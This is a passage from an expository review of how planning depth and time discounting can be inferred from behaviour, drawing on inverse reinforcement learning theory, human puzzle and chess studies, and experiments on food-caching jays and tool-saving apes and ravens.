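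A person who discounts hyperbolically can change her mind merely because time has passed. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of joining a gym, with the discount parameter k set to 1. Joining has a reward of −1 now, exercising has a reward of −16 in the next period, and the benefit is 30 in the period after that. Before she joins, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

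Her behaviour depends on how she deals with this reversal. If she does not foresee it, she buys a membership and never uses it. If she foresees it but cannot hold herself to the original plan, she does not join. If she can hold herself to the plan, she joins and exercises. The same aims and discounting can therefore produce three different behaviours.

Different kinds of discounting can also produce the same behaviour. A person with exponential discounting and a γ of 0.5 would value the plan at −1 − 8 + 7.5 = −1.5 and not join, like the hyperbolic discounter who knows she would not go. The unused membership is more informative, because no exponential discounter who knew these payoffs would pay for something she was certain not to use.

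Skalse and Abate also prove a more general result for tasks with a definite end. Suppose an observer knows exactly how a person discounts future rewards and has unlimited data on her choices in one environment. For nearly every such environment, the observer still cannot infer her rewards well enough to predict what she would do if she weighted the next period differently.

In the grain example, suppose eating the sack is worth 2 to a household with a γ of 0.5. The household might value sowing for the three sacks it will harvest, which are worth 1.5 today. Or it might not care about the harvest but enjoy the work of sowing, which it values at 1.5. Either way, it eats the sack. If its γ rose to 0.9, the harvest would be worth 2.7, so a household that wanted the harvest would sow, but one that enjoyed the work would still eat the sack. The same problem arises when we ask what impatient people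 would choose if they took a longer view.

The mathematics also covers planning depth, because Skalse and Abate treat an agent that plans n steps ahead as one that gives full weight to rewards up to n steps away and none to later ones. This treatment does not distinguish an agent that cannot foresee later rewards from one that foresees them but does not care about them.

#### Watching several people with the same aim

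Observing several agents can help if they want the same thing but differ in patience. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) consider cases such as intensive care doctors, who may share a goal but differ in how quickly they take patients off a ventilator. They simulated experts with the same reward function but different discount factors (γ), then tried combinations of γ values in steps of 0.01 to see which could explain the experts' behaviour.

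In a simple test problem with two experts, Yao and colleagues could find a reward function for every pair of discount factors that reproduced both experts' behaviour exactly. But about 40 per cent of these reward functions transferred badly to new tasks, with an error above the threshold of 0.5. A wrong discount factor can thus go unnoticed until the situation changes, as with the households when the yield was always three.

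In all three problems tested, only the true discount factors fitted the behaviour of three experts. Each extra expert adds an equation for every action in every situation, but only one unknown for every situation, plus that expert's discount factor, γ, so wrong combinations are soon ruled out. The result depends heavily on the experts having exactly the same aims. Two real doctors may differ in how they weigh a patient's discomfort against the risk of having to put the tube back, and an observer who assumed identical aims could mistake that for a difference in patience.

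### Can simplicity separate aims from flaws?

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that simplicity is not enough to infer an agent's aims and flaws from its behaviour.

We can divide an agent into a reward function, which describes what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the agent's biases and limits, such as a short planning depth. Suppose an observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation. Even then, any reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because some planner will turn it into exactly those actions.

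This also applies to the seed-yield test. Suppose a household eats its sack at every yield below five and sows it at every yield above. It may be a planner that wants food and has a γ of 0.2. But the behaviour also fits a household that never looks ahead and enjoys eating at low yields and sowing at high ones. It fits a household that wants nothing and acts this way mechanically, or one that hates food and always picks the option that is worst by its own standards. The household's choices do not rule out these alternatives, and the neighbour rejects them because of what she already believes about people.

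Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity does not exclude these far-fetched pairs of planner and reward function. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Every candidate pair generates the agent's behaviour, so none can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour itself. The far-fetched pairs need only a few lines beyond that description, for instance "reward the agent for whatever it does", so they are close to the simplest possible. A realistic account of a person has to add much more, such as how strongly each bias affects her in each situation. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account would have to include that difference.

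Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this last step but do not prove it, and a compact theory of human error would undermine it. Their result about reversed aims does not depend on the conjecture. An account in which a person wants something and pursues it imperfectly is about as long as one in which she wants the opposite and her planner is also reversed, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer either.

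If two accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, choosing between them makes no difference to prediction. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes this point about scientific theories whose predictions can never differ. The choice does matter to someone who wants to help. A neighbour who thinks the household wants food will bring it grain, and one who thinks it hates food will take grain away. The choice also matters for judging competence, because whether the household has made a mistake depends on whether it wants food or enjoys sowing at high yields.

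Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, accept the impossibility result but argue that the necessary assumptions about the agent can be much weaker than perfect rationality. A researcher can fix some features of the agent and estimate the others from its behaviour. For example, she might assume that a doctor wants patients to recover, and then estimate how biased the doctor's beliefs about a disease are. Armstrong and Mindermann also hope that a few modest assumptions will be enough. They note that people routinely judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree. Observation alone cannot produce this agreement, so people must already share assumptions about what others want and how they reason.

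The two sides therefore disagree little about what is possible. The reply is convincing in everyday cases, since hardly anyone doubts that farmers want to eat, but less so when the planning horizon itself is in question. A researcher who assumes that people plan perfectly will attribute every failure of foresight to impatience, while one who fixes the discount factor γ at 0.99 will make the opposite error. Both will get a precise answer, and more data of the same kind will not correct it.

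### Which data help

Under modest assumptions, such as that people want food, some data can separate the explanations. Changing the payoff distinguishes planners from households that follow a fixed rule, and changing the delay can show what kind of planner a household is. For example, the neighbour could offer seed for crops that take one, two or three years to ripen, and record the smallest yield for which each household will sow each crop.

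| Household | Crop ripe in 1 year | Crop ripe in 2 years | Crop ripe in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounting, γ = 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Hyperbolic discounting, k = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| γ = 0.9, but plans only two years ahead | 1.1 | 1.2 | Never sows |
| γ = 0.9, with a 44% risk of raiders each year | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The exponential and hyperbolic households make the same choices about a one-year crop but different choices when the delay is longer. The household that plans two years ahead is easy to recognise, because it will sow a two-year crop for a very small yield, but no yield will persuade it to sow a three-year one. Impatience alone never has this effect, since a large enough harvest will persuade any planner whose discount factor γ is above zero to wait.

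To tell the impatient household from the patient one threatened by raiders, the neighbour has to change the danger, because delays do not distinguish them. If a wall keeps the raiders out, the patient household will sow a three-year crop at a yield of 1.4, while the impatient one will still demand a yield of 8. For the common field, the equivalent test would be an enforceable agreement to share the harvest according to what each household sowed.

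Changing what the agent knows can also help. Jiang and colleagues showed that a patient agent with a poor model of the world may sensibly plan as if it were impatient. If better information leads it to act for the longer term, at least some of its apparent impatience was caution about its own forecasts.

Observing the same agent in several environments also helps. Armstrong and Mindermann note that if an agent always chooses optimally, a wide enough range of environments removes all the important ambiguity about its rewards. This may not work for agents that make systematic mistakes, because the mistakes can change with the environment.

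Researchers can also ask people which of two outcomes they prefer, but the answers need interpretation too. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) studied comparisons between short segments of behaviour. In one example, the first segment shows a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. Someone who adds up the rewards within each segment will prefer the first, because nothing bad has happened yet, but someone who judges how good the decisions were will prefer the second.

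Knox and colleagues proved that if people judge segments of behaviour by the quality of the decisions, unlimited comparisons are enough to recover a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour. If people only add up the rewards in each segment, this can fail, for example when each segment lasts a single step, because the total then contains nothing about the future and so nothing about γ. The assumption that people judge decision quality also predicted real people's answers better in a simulated driving task. However, it requires people to recognise good decisions, which is much harder for a fifty-year plan than for a driving task.

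Evidence about how an agent decides can distinguish between agents that make the same choices. A household that follows the custom has no use for a forecast of next year's yield, whereas a planner who is close to her switching point would pay for one. An observer can record which facts a person looks up and how long she hesitates, or read a chess program's code to see how many moves ahead it searches. Such evidence can still be ambiguous. A household might ask about the yield out of curiosity and then follow the custom, or it might keep its seed because it has learned to value a full store, without picturing the next harvest.

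## How far ahead people plan in games and puzzles

The rules of a game or puzzle define the player's goal, which removes much of the ambiguity found in everyday behaviour. A player is also unlikely to care less about a reward because it comes a minute later. If she misses a winning move, she probably either did not look far enough ahead or misjudged what she saw. Researchers can therefore estimate her planning depth by simulating players that look different numbers of steps ahead and finding the one whose choices best match hers.

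### Puzzles with a known minimum depth

For *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues designed 90 puzzles for a mobile phone. Each puzzle showed a grid with up to eight gems. Players had 60 seconds to trace a path that collected every gem without passing through the same point twice. They could backtrack, but faster solutions earned more points.

The simplest strategy is to always go to the nearest gem. But if there are two gems and the nearer one is in a dead end, a player who goes there first cannot get out to reach the other. The player would see this problem by considering both gems before moving. Eluchans and colleagues therefore measured planning depth in gems. Their simulated planner with depth n finds all the paths that reach n gems, follows the shortest, and then plans again from there. A puzzle's minimum depth is the smallest n at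 which this planner can solve it. The minimum depths of the puzzles ranged from 1 to 8.

The analysis covered the 65 of 160 participants who tried at least 80 of the puzzles. For each puzzle, the researchers counted how many gems people collected before they first backtracked, which gives an idea of their initial plan. They compared these counts with 500 runs of each of eight planners that differed only in depth. In every group of puzzles, the planner with exactly the minimum depth was most often the best fit. A model that adjusted its depth to the puzzle also explained people's choices better than any model with a fixed depth.

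The same people thus appeared to plan one step ahead on some puzzles and eight steps ahead on others. An observer who had given them only easy puzzles might have concluded that they could not plan more than two gems ahead. A measured depth of 2 may mean only that the problem required no more, so testing a person's limit requires harder problems.

The results on the harder puzzles are less clear. People's choices looked more random, and the planners fitted them better when they sometimes made a random move. Once Eluchans and colleagues allowed for these random moves, a planner that adjusted its depth fitted no better than one that always looked eight gems ahead. Some people may therefore have tried to plan the whole path every time and made mistakes.

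Nobody told people how far ahead each puzzle required them to plan, and the experiment also doesn't show how they found the right depth. They may have judged each puzzle's difficulty at a glance, or they may have tried short plans first and looked further only when those failed. In the second case, they would stop at the minimum depth without judging the difficulty. People also preferred routes through well-connected points, even when a shorter route was available. This keeps options open and can save a player from an unforeseen dead end.

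### Why the chess estimates disagree

Psychologists have studied planning depth in chess since the 1940s, when Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while they chose a move. He found that grandmasters chose better moves than weaker experts but did not search noticeably deeper. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players’ Thinking Revisited*, repeated the experiment with 48 Swiss players, who had up to 30 minutes to find the best move in one of de Groot's positions. He measured depth in plies (moves by one side). The table groups the players by Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength.

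| Level | Elo rating | Average depth (plies) | First moves considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 2200–2450 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Experts | 2000–2200 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Class A | 1800–2000 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Class B | 1600–1800 | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Masters looked about two plies further ahead than the weakest group and considered fewer first moves than most other groups. A Class A player searched the deepest line, at 23 plies. Gobet suggests that this player did not know when to stop, perhaps because he could not judge a position until he had reached a very simple endgame. Masters can stop sooner because they recognise good and bad positions from experience, another case of learned values replacing calculation.

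Estimates of how far strong players look ahead vary widely. Eluchans and colleagues cite classical studies in which top players looked an average of 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead and a maximum of 6.8 to 9.1. They also cite a later study that put the average for grandmasters at 13.8.

The difficulty of the positions explains much of this difference. In de Groot's position, a player with enough knowledge could see that White was winning without looking more than nine plies ahead. Campitelli and Gobet (2004), the source of the 13.8 figure, used complex positions and found that stronger players searched much deeper. Some of their measures of search were ten times higher than in earlier studies. Their players performed much like earlier samples on tests of memory and quick decisions, so the harder positions are a better explanation than differences between the players. Campitelli and Gobet concluded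 that previous research had "vastly underestimated experts' search potential".

The units are also confusing. The maximum of 9.1, which is the average for Gobet's masters, is in plies, so it equals four to five moves by each side. If the 13.8 is also in plies, it equals about seven moves by each side.

Stronger players do not always look further ahead. Gobet describes a study by Pertti Saariluoma in which players had ten minutes to solve tactical positions. Masters looked an average of 5.1 moves ahead and considered 52 positions. International masters and grandmasters, who are stronger, considered 23 positions and looked an average of 3.6 moves ahead, the lowest of the classical averages.

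Deep search is only part of what makes a chess player strong. Elo ratings explained 29 per cent of the variation in the quality of the moves Gobet's players chose, and still explained 18 per cent after he controlled for how much and how deeply they searched. Saariluoma found that when masters could force checkmate in two ways, they usually chose the familiar sequence even though it took more moves. They were relying on memory, but an observer who saw only the long winning sequence might think they had calculated it.

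*Expertise in complex decision making*, a more recent replication of de Groot's study by Connors, Burns and Campitelli, found that grandmasters and international masters searched faster than weaker players. The results otherwise supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

### Practice and first encounters

Chess is so complex that researchers have struggled to predict individual players' moves. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler game, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a row wins.

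Their computer model values a position by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth. It then explores the most promising continuations, discards moves it rates poorly and occasionally misses a pattern, as a distracted person might. The researchers adjusted the model until its choices resembled those of a particular player. They estimated the player's planning depth as the length of the line of play that the adjusted model rated highest, counting both sides' moves.

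The estimated planning depth of thirty players rose by about one move over five sessions, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their Elo ratings rose by 90 points, of which van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Planning depth also increased among 1,000 users of a mobile version over their first 100 games.

With 20 seconds per move instead of 5, people planned about 0.6 moves further ahead but won no more often against comparable opponents. The model suggests they also overlooked more patterns, which may have cancelled out the benefit.

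The estimated depths were mostly between 4 and 6 moves, more than players tended to report. One reason is that the model often keeps searching after its choice of move is effectively settled. A version that stops earlier gives lower depths, and players' choices are not enough to determine which stopping rule is right. Estimated depth increased with practice under a range of stopping rules, so that finding is better established than the figure of 4 to 6 moves.

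The model also misses some regularities in how people play. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, trained neural networks on 10.9 million games from the mobile version. The best network predicted people's moves better than the model did, and the comparison pointed to missing factors in the model: opening habits, overlooked moves and endgame planning. A version of the model that weighted defence differently closed only about a tenth of the gap. Any of these missing factors could affect the estimated depth.

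All of these players had some practice. To study how people play without any, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, created 121 board games, nearly all of them new to the participants. In one experiment, 302 people played a selection of the games once each. In 37 of 41 games, the best match for people's moves was a simulated player that looked only one move ahead and considered how far that move helped its own side or blocked its opponent. It did better than a player that looked about five moves ahead and judged positions in a more sophisticated way, and better than one that moved at random.

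The exceptions included noughts and crosses, a game people already knew, and some games in which completing a row loses. Deeper planners also fitted about as well towards the end of a game, when there were fewer moves to consider.

Newcomers seem to look one move ahead, while four-in-a-row players seem to look four to six moves ahead. Practice alone probably does not explain this gap, since five sessions added only about one move. Some of the difference must come from the models used to estimate depth. The expert model that Collins and colleagues used also judged positions differently from the simple one, so its poor fit cannot be attributed to depth alone.

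People can take the end of a game into account while looking only one step ahead at each move. Another 238 people judged how fair the new games were without playing them. Their answers were close to those of a model that simulated about six complete games, with both sides looking one step ahead to choose each move. This resembles the random play to the end that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, except that the moves are not random.

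### Evidence from reaction times

The time people take to choose can help check an estimate of their planning depth based on their moves. In *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* (Snider, Lee and colleagues, 2015), people watched rows of disks scroll down a touchscreen. At each row, the player had to touch one of the two disks above the last one she had touched, and larger disks earned more points. Suppose a disk worth 64 leads to one worth 16, while a disk worth 16 leads to one worth 81. A player who looks one row ahead takes the 64 and ends up with 80 points, but a player who looks two rows ahead takes the 16 and ends up with 97.

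At the slower speed, people's scores were equally consistent with looking four rows ahead and replanning after every step, or looking five rows ahead and replanning every three or four steps. When the disks moved three times as fast, the estimated depth fell to two rows with replanning after every step, or three rows with less frequent replanning.

The amount of calculation can explain this trade-off. Looking four rows ahead means comparing 16 paths of four disks, or 64 values, while looking five rows ahead means comparing 32 paths of five disks, or 160 values. Someone who could do only a fixed amount of calculation per step would therefore have to replan less than half as often to look one row further ahead.

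Scores are only a rough measure of how far ahead people plan. In simulations that varied how far the player looked ahead on the early rows, the best combination of depths earned 93 per cent of the possible points and the worst 86 per cent. Snider and colleagues therefore also examined individual moves. Using only the moves that matched exactly one planning depth, they estimated average depths of 3.3 rows at the slower speed and 2.8 at the faster one.

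A person who looks four rows ahead has less to work out once fewer than four rows remain, so she should choose faster from then on. Participants' reaction times did drop at about the row that their estimated depth predicted. This makes it more likely that the estimates reflect real planning, although there were only six participants, including two of the researchers, and all had trained extensively.

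Van Opheusden and colleagues ran similar checks in four-in-a-row. People took longer in positions where the model searched more, with an average correlation of 0.35. In a separate test with ten players, the squares people looked at overlapped with those the model considered, with an average correlation of 0.54. If the model had only imitated people's final choices, there would be little reason to expect either result.

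### Recording what people look up

A researcher can also hide future payoffs and record which ones a person uncovers before choosing. In 2002 Eric Johnson, Colin Camerer, Sankar Sen and Talia Rymon used this method to study bargaining. Two players had to divide $5. If the second player rejected the first player's offer, the sum fell to $2.50 and she made the next offer. If the first player rejected that, the sum fell to $1.25 and he made the final offer.

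A selfish player can work out his opening offer by reasoning backward from the last round. In that round he could keep almost all of the remaining $1.25, so in the round before, the second player would have to offer him about $1.25 of the $2.50 then available, leaving her with about $1.25. He therefore needs to offer her only about $1.25 at the start. Most people offered considerably more, either because they wanted to be fair or because they had not worked through the later rounds.

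The sums were hidden in boxes on a screen, and each box opened when the player moved the cursor over it. People looked mainly at the first sum and sometimes never opened the later ones, which showed a failure to look ahead that their offers alone could not have shown. They also offered too much when they knew they were playing against a computer, where fairness should not have mattered. After the researchers taught them to reason backwards from the last round, they looked at the later sums more and made offers close to $1.25.

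Look-up records are better evidence of what people ignore than of what they use, because a player may open a box and then ignore or misunderstand the number inside. If she never opens the box, she can't have used the number except by guessing it.

Hiding the payoffs may also change how people plan. *Approximate planning in spatial search* (Kryven, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which people paid to reveal rewards on a branching map before choosing a route. People weighed the cost of each look against its likely benefit, so they might leave a distant reward covered if revealing it cost too much. Someone who looked up few rewards would then be economizing, and might look further ahead if the information were free.

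Kryven and colleagues asked people to find a hidden exit in a maze in as few steps as possible. Models with a limited planning horizon best explained people's mistakes. The researchers represented this limit with a discount factor, γ. Because the steps were only seconds apart, a low γ here reflects a short planning horizon rather than impatience.

### From minutes to decades

These experiments cover very short periods. The gem puzzles lasted up to a minute and Gobet's chess players had half an hour. Even the practice experiment in four-in-a-row consisted of separate short games. The rules stayed the same, and players soon found out whether they had succeeded. None of the experiments tested whether anyone can carry out a plan over decades, when the rules may change and the result may come too late to learn from.

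Counting how many moves ahead a player calculates can miss long-term planning, even within a single game. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, therefore classifies look-ahead separately from strategic planning, which organises moves around longer-term goals. For example, a player might exchange pieces as part of a thirty-move plan to reach an endgame that suits her, while calculating only five plies ahead.

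As with a discount factor, the time covered by a given number of steps depends on how long each step is. Five plies in a chess game may take a few minutes, while five career decisions may take most of a working life. We cannot infer from how far ahead someone plans in a game how many years ahead she plans in life, because outside the game she has to decide for herself what counts as a step.

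## Whether animals that store food and save tools are planning

Many animals do things that benefit them only much later. Geese fly south before winter, and some jays survive the cold months mainly on food they hid the season before. Nicola Clayton, who studies animal minds at the University of Cambridge, told the journalist Susan Milius that actions with future benefits do not necessarily demonstrate planning. The animal may only be showing an innate or learned response to a cue. A cat, for instance, may have learned that food follows the sound of a car in the driveway.

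An animal that stores food or saves tools out of instinct, or because doing so was rewarded in the past, prepares for the future without working out what will happen. Researchers cannot ask an animal for its reasons, so to test for planning they look for preparations that neither instinct nor past reward could explain.

### Acting for a need the animal does not yet feel

According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which Zentall (2025) restates in *Episodic memory in animals?*, only humans can act to satisfy a need they do not currently have. A hungry lion can spend an hour stalking a zebra, but if the hypothesis is right, a lion that has just eaten its fill cannot prepare for tomorrow's hunger.

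The hypothesis sets no limit on how far ahead an animal can plan for a need it already feels, so a hungry ape could work out a two-day route to a fruit tree without refuting it. An ape with a full stomach that put food aside for the same evening would refute it.

Thom and Clayton (2015), in *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking*, consider this too narrow a test of thinking about the future. Even people struggle to separate present from future needs; for example, they buy too much food when they shop hungry. Thom and Clayton also doubt that any pass-or-fail test will be useful for long, because thinking about the future draws on several abilities, such as memory and navigation, and species are unlikely to share exactly the same mixture.

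A second standard test is the "spoon test", which an animal passes by picking up a tool now for a problem it will meet later, somewhere else. The psychologist Endel Tulving took the idea from an Estonian children's story about a girl who dreams of a party where she cannot eat the pudding because she has no spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. Wolfgang Köhler, who studied chimpanzees, had proposed a similar experiment in the 1920s, in which the reward is in one room, the means of getting it is in another, and the animal can enter the two rooms only at different times.

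### Jays that store food where they expect none

In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues tested whether scrub-jays would store food for the next morning. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) describe the design in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*. On six consecutive mornings each jay had access to one of two compartments, only one of which contained food during the first two hours. The jay could eat freely for the rest of the day. On the sixth evening, for the only time in the experiment, the researchers let it hide food in both compartments. The jays hid more in the one where they had gone without breakfast. In a second experiment each compartment offered a different food at breakfast, and the jays preferred to hide in each compartment the food that had not been offered there.

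The jays had only one chance to hide food, so they could not have learned from digging it up that one hiding place was better than the other. But they may simply tend to spread each kind of food evenly, which would protect them from a thief that raids one place. Wild American crows do something similar with walnuts. Observers never saw them hide nuts near the tree the nuts came from, and the crows carried some as far as two kilometres.

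Amodio and colleagues designed an experiment in which a bird that plans and a bird that evens out its supplies would hide different foods. Eurasian jays visited three compartments in rotation over nine days, while the food alternated daily between peanuts and macadamia nuts. A jay that visited the first compartment on days 1, 4 and 7 might find peanuts, macadamia nuts and peanuts. If the pattern continued, it would find macadamia nuts there on day 10, so a jay planning for that visit should hide peanuts. A jay that evened out past supplies should hide macadamia nuts, because it had found them there only once.

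The six jays that reached the test did neither. Amodio and colleagues compared 13 explanations, and the most probable of these, at 0.997, was that each bird had its own favourite food and ignored the compartment. The planning explanation had a probability of 0.0014, and its support came from a single bird. A simpler version of the experiment, in which the jays found either food or an empty bowl, also supported neither explanation.

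These results do not rule out planning in jays. One of the six birds hid nothing and another hid a single nut, and a jay had to combine two overlapping cycles to predict day 10. The birds were also a different species from Raby's. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (Davies and Clayton, 2024) reports another negative result, from Canada jays. The evidence that any jay plans for breakfast therefore still depends heavily on Raby's original experiments.

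Other experiments tested the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis more directly. A jay that has eaten its fill of one food temporarily loses interest in that food but not in others. Scrub-jays and Eurasian jays in this state still hid that food when it was the one they would lack later. However, they hid and recovered food over several sessions, so they may have repeated what had worked the first time. Davies and Clayton report that squirrel monkeys also acted to meet needs they did not yet feel, while rats and rhesus macaques seemed not to.

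Food storing also shows how hard it is to measure an animal's patience. In *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, jays hid as much food in trays they would get back after 49 hours as in trays they would get back after one hour. This would imply a discount factor close to 1 if the jays were taking the delay into account, but they may not have been, because scrub-jays keep hiding food even when they gain nothing from recovering it.

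### Apes and ravens that save tools

The best-known spoon tests used great apes and ravens. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught bonobos and orangutans to get a reward from an apparatus with a tube or a hook. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose between the working tool and three useless objects. The ape had to leave the room, and if it had taken the working tool, it could use it when it returned.

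Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath adapted this for ravens in 2017. Their birds learned to drop a stone into an apparatus and to hand a person a bottle cap, which served as a token. Each action earned a high-quality piece of food. In two of the four experiments, the ravens could also take a small, less attractive reward immediately. The table lists the main experiments in the order the researchers ran them.

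| Animals | Object to save | Wait before using it | Trials | Correct by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apes | Tube | 1 hour | 16 | 25% |
| Apes | Tube | 14 hours | 12 | 25% |
| Apes | Hook | 1 hour | 16 | 25% |
| Ravens | Stone or token | 15 minutes | 14 with stone, 36 with token | 25% |
| Ravens, small reward on offer | Stone or token | 15 minutes | 14 with each | 20% |
| Ravens | Stone or token | 17 hours | 6 with each | 25% |
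| Ravens, small reward on offer | Stone or token | None | 14 with each | 20% |

Both groups chose the working object more often than expected by chance, and the ravens were almost perfect in their last two experiments. Mulcahy and Call also ran a control in which two other apes received the reward for bringing back the hook, without using it. They reasoned that if the first apes had only learned that carrying the tool led to food, these two should do just as well. The two apes returned with the right tool only 2 times out of 16, and Mulcahy and Call concluded that the first apes had planned.

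### How learned value could produce the same choices

In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) asked whether ordinary learning from rewards could explain these results. He simulated both studies with a model in which an animal meets a situation, performs a behaviour and arrives in a new situation.

The simulated animal has two kinds of memory. One, v(S→B), is its estimate of how much it gains by performing B in situation S. The other, w(S), is the learned value of the situation itself. Each situation also has a fixed inborn value, u, which is high for food and zero for a tool. After each step the animal updates both memories:

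change in v(S→B) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

change in w(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Each update moves the old estimate a fraction of the way towards the total value of whatever came next. The learning rate, α, sets that fraction.

The animal then picks a behaviour at random, but favours those with higher estimates:

probability of B in S = exp(β × v(S→B)) / Σ exp(β × v(S→B′))

The sum runs over every behaviour B′ open to the animal. If β is 0, the animal ignores its estimates and chooses at random. If β is large, it nearly always picks the behaviour with the highest estimate.

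Lind set α to 0.2, β to 1, every starting v to 1 and the value of the good food to 6. A simplified example starts the learned values at 0 and ignores the penalty of 0.1 that he attached to each action. The animal sees the tool, takes it, faces the apparatus, uses the tool and eats.

On the first run, taking the tool leads only to the apparatus, which has no learned value yet, so the estimate for taking the tool falls to 1 + 0.2 × (0 − 1) = 0.8. Using the tool produces food, so the estimate for using it rises to 1 + 0.2 × (6 − 1) = 2. The apparatus gains a learned value of 0.2 × (6 − 0) = 1.2.

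On the second run, taking the tool leads to something worth 1.2. The estimate for taking it rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × (1.2 − 0.8) = 0.88, and the tool itself gains its first learned value, 0.2 × (1.2 − 0) = 0.24. The food's value has spread back from the apparatus to the tool, and it keeps spreading as the runs continue.

| Runs completed | Learned value of apparatus | Learned value of tool | Estimate for taking tool | Chance of choosing tool |
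|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 21% |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 23% |
| 5 | 4.03 | 1.58 | 1.90 | 45% |
| 10 | 5.36 | 3.75 | 3.85 | 85% |

The last column shows how often the animal picks the tool over three useless objects, each of which still has an estimate of 1. After ten runs it picks the tool 85 per cent of the time, without looking ahead. A long wait before using the tool makes little difference, because both kinds of memory last.

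#### What the simulations reproduced

Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each study with the same settings. They chose the working object more often than the useless ones. Like the real apes, the simulated apes improved with the tube and got worse when they had to switch to the hook.

The ravens also did better than the apes in both the simulations and the real studies. Lind attributes this to the ravens' training. They had at least 35 practice trials with the token, while the apes had at least 11 with the tube and 5 with the hook. The ravens had also handled the useless objects beforehand without reward. In the example above, five such unrewarded experiences would lower the estimate for each useless object from 1 to 0.33 and raise the chance of choosing the tool after ten runs from 85 to 92 per cent.

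The model also explains why the ravens ignored the small reward. Lind gave that reward a value of 2, while the learned value of taking the stone or token approaches 6 with enough practice. At those values, a simulated raven is about 55 times as likely to take the stone as the small reward. The apparent self-control comes from the stone's higher learned value.

Animals that followed a simpler rule, without the learned value w, never learned to take the tool and increasingly chose the small reward. Under this rule, the estimate for taking the tool depends only on what follows immediately, which is an apparatus with no inborn value. The estimate therefore falls from 1 to 0.8, then to 0.64, and reaches 0.11 after ten runs. Researchers who reject learning as an explanation because this rule fails have ruled out only the version without w.

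The full model fitted some results badly. It underestimated how often the ravens chose the stone, perhaps because people had raised the real birds and given them much more experience with objects and tests than the simulated ones had. When the ravens were offered a small reward and had to wait, their success with the token fell more than the model predicted. The fit was worst for the control in which apes did not have to use the hook. The simulated apes chose correctly much more often than the real ones. Lind suggests that the connection between the hook and the reward was less clear in this experiment, and that a larger penalty for carrying the hook would reduce the gap. This is plausible, but adjusting the model after seeing the result provides only weak support for it.

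Lind compared average success rates and did not know what the real animals had learned before the studies began. His simulations therefore show that learned value is enough to produce the main patterns, and he concludes only that learned value cannot be ruled out as an explanation. His model has no changing states such as hunger, so it does not cover animals that specialise in storing food.

Part of the disagreement is over what "planning" means. Osvath and Kabadayi define flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond what the animal can currently sense, in areas where it has no inborn tendency. Lind's simulated animals meet this definition, but they cannot imagine an outcome or compare two possible futures. They resemble a chess player who recognises a good position without calculating any moves. If the apparatus began to require a different tool, they would keep taking the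 old one until enough failures had lowered the value they had learned for it.

### Tests that learned value alone should not pass

An obvious improvement is to stop rewarding the correct choice during the test. In the ape and raven studies, an animal that took the right object usually got food for it later, so it could keep learning during the test. Lind recommends unrewarded tests, which show only what an animal learned beforehand. But an object that became valuable to the animal in training stays valuable for a while without further reward, so the test also needs a problem in which the most valuable object is the wrong choice.

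In one study, researchers showed children a problem and later let them choose between two objects they had learned to value, only one of which would solve it. Children under five chose at random, although they remembered which problem they had seen. They would presumably have passed an ordinary spoon test, in which only the right object has any value.

Osvath and Persson (2013), in *Great apes can defer exchange*, argued that apes do not simply collect whatever has brought them the most food. They pointed to an experiment by Valérie Dufour and Elisabeth Sterck, in which chimpanzees had extensive practice in exchanging an object with a person for food. The chimpanzees failed when they had to collect the object an hour before the exchange, even though they succeeded in a similar task with a tool.

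Osvath and Persson then tried a similar exchange with two chimpanzees and two orangutans, and both species could do it. This makes the earlier failure hard to interpret. Osvath and Persson think it possible that dealing with a person confused the first chimpanzees, in which case their failure is weak evidence about how apes choose tools. They also mention an earlier study in which apes gave up a small favourite reward for a tool. That study included checks on whether the apes valued the tool only because it had brought food before.

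#### A crow that needs a different tool each time

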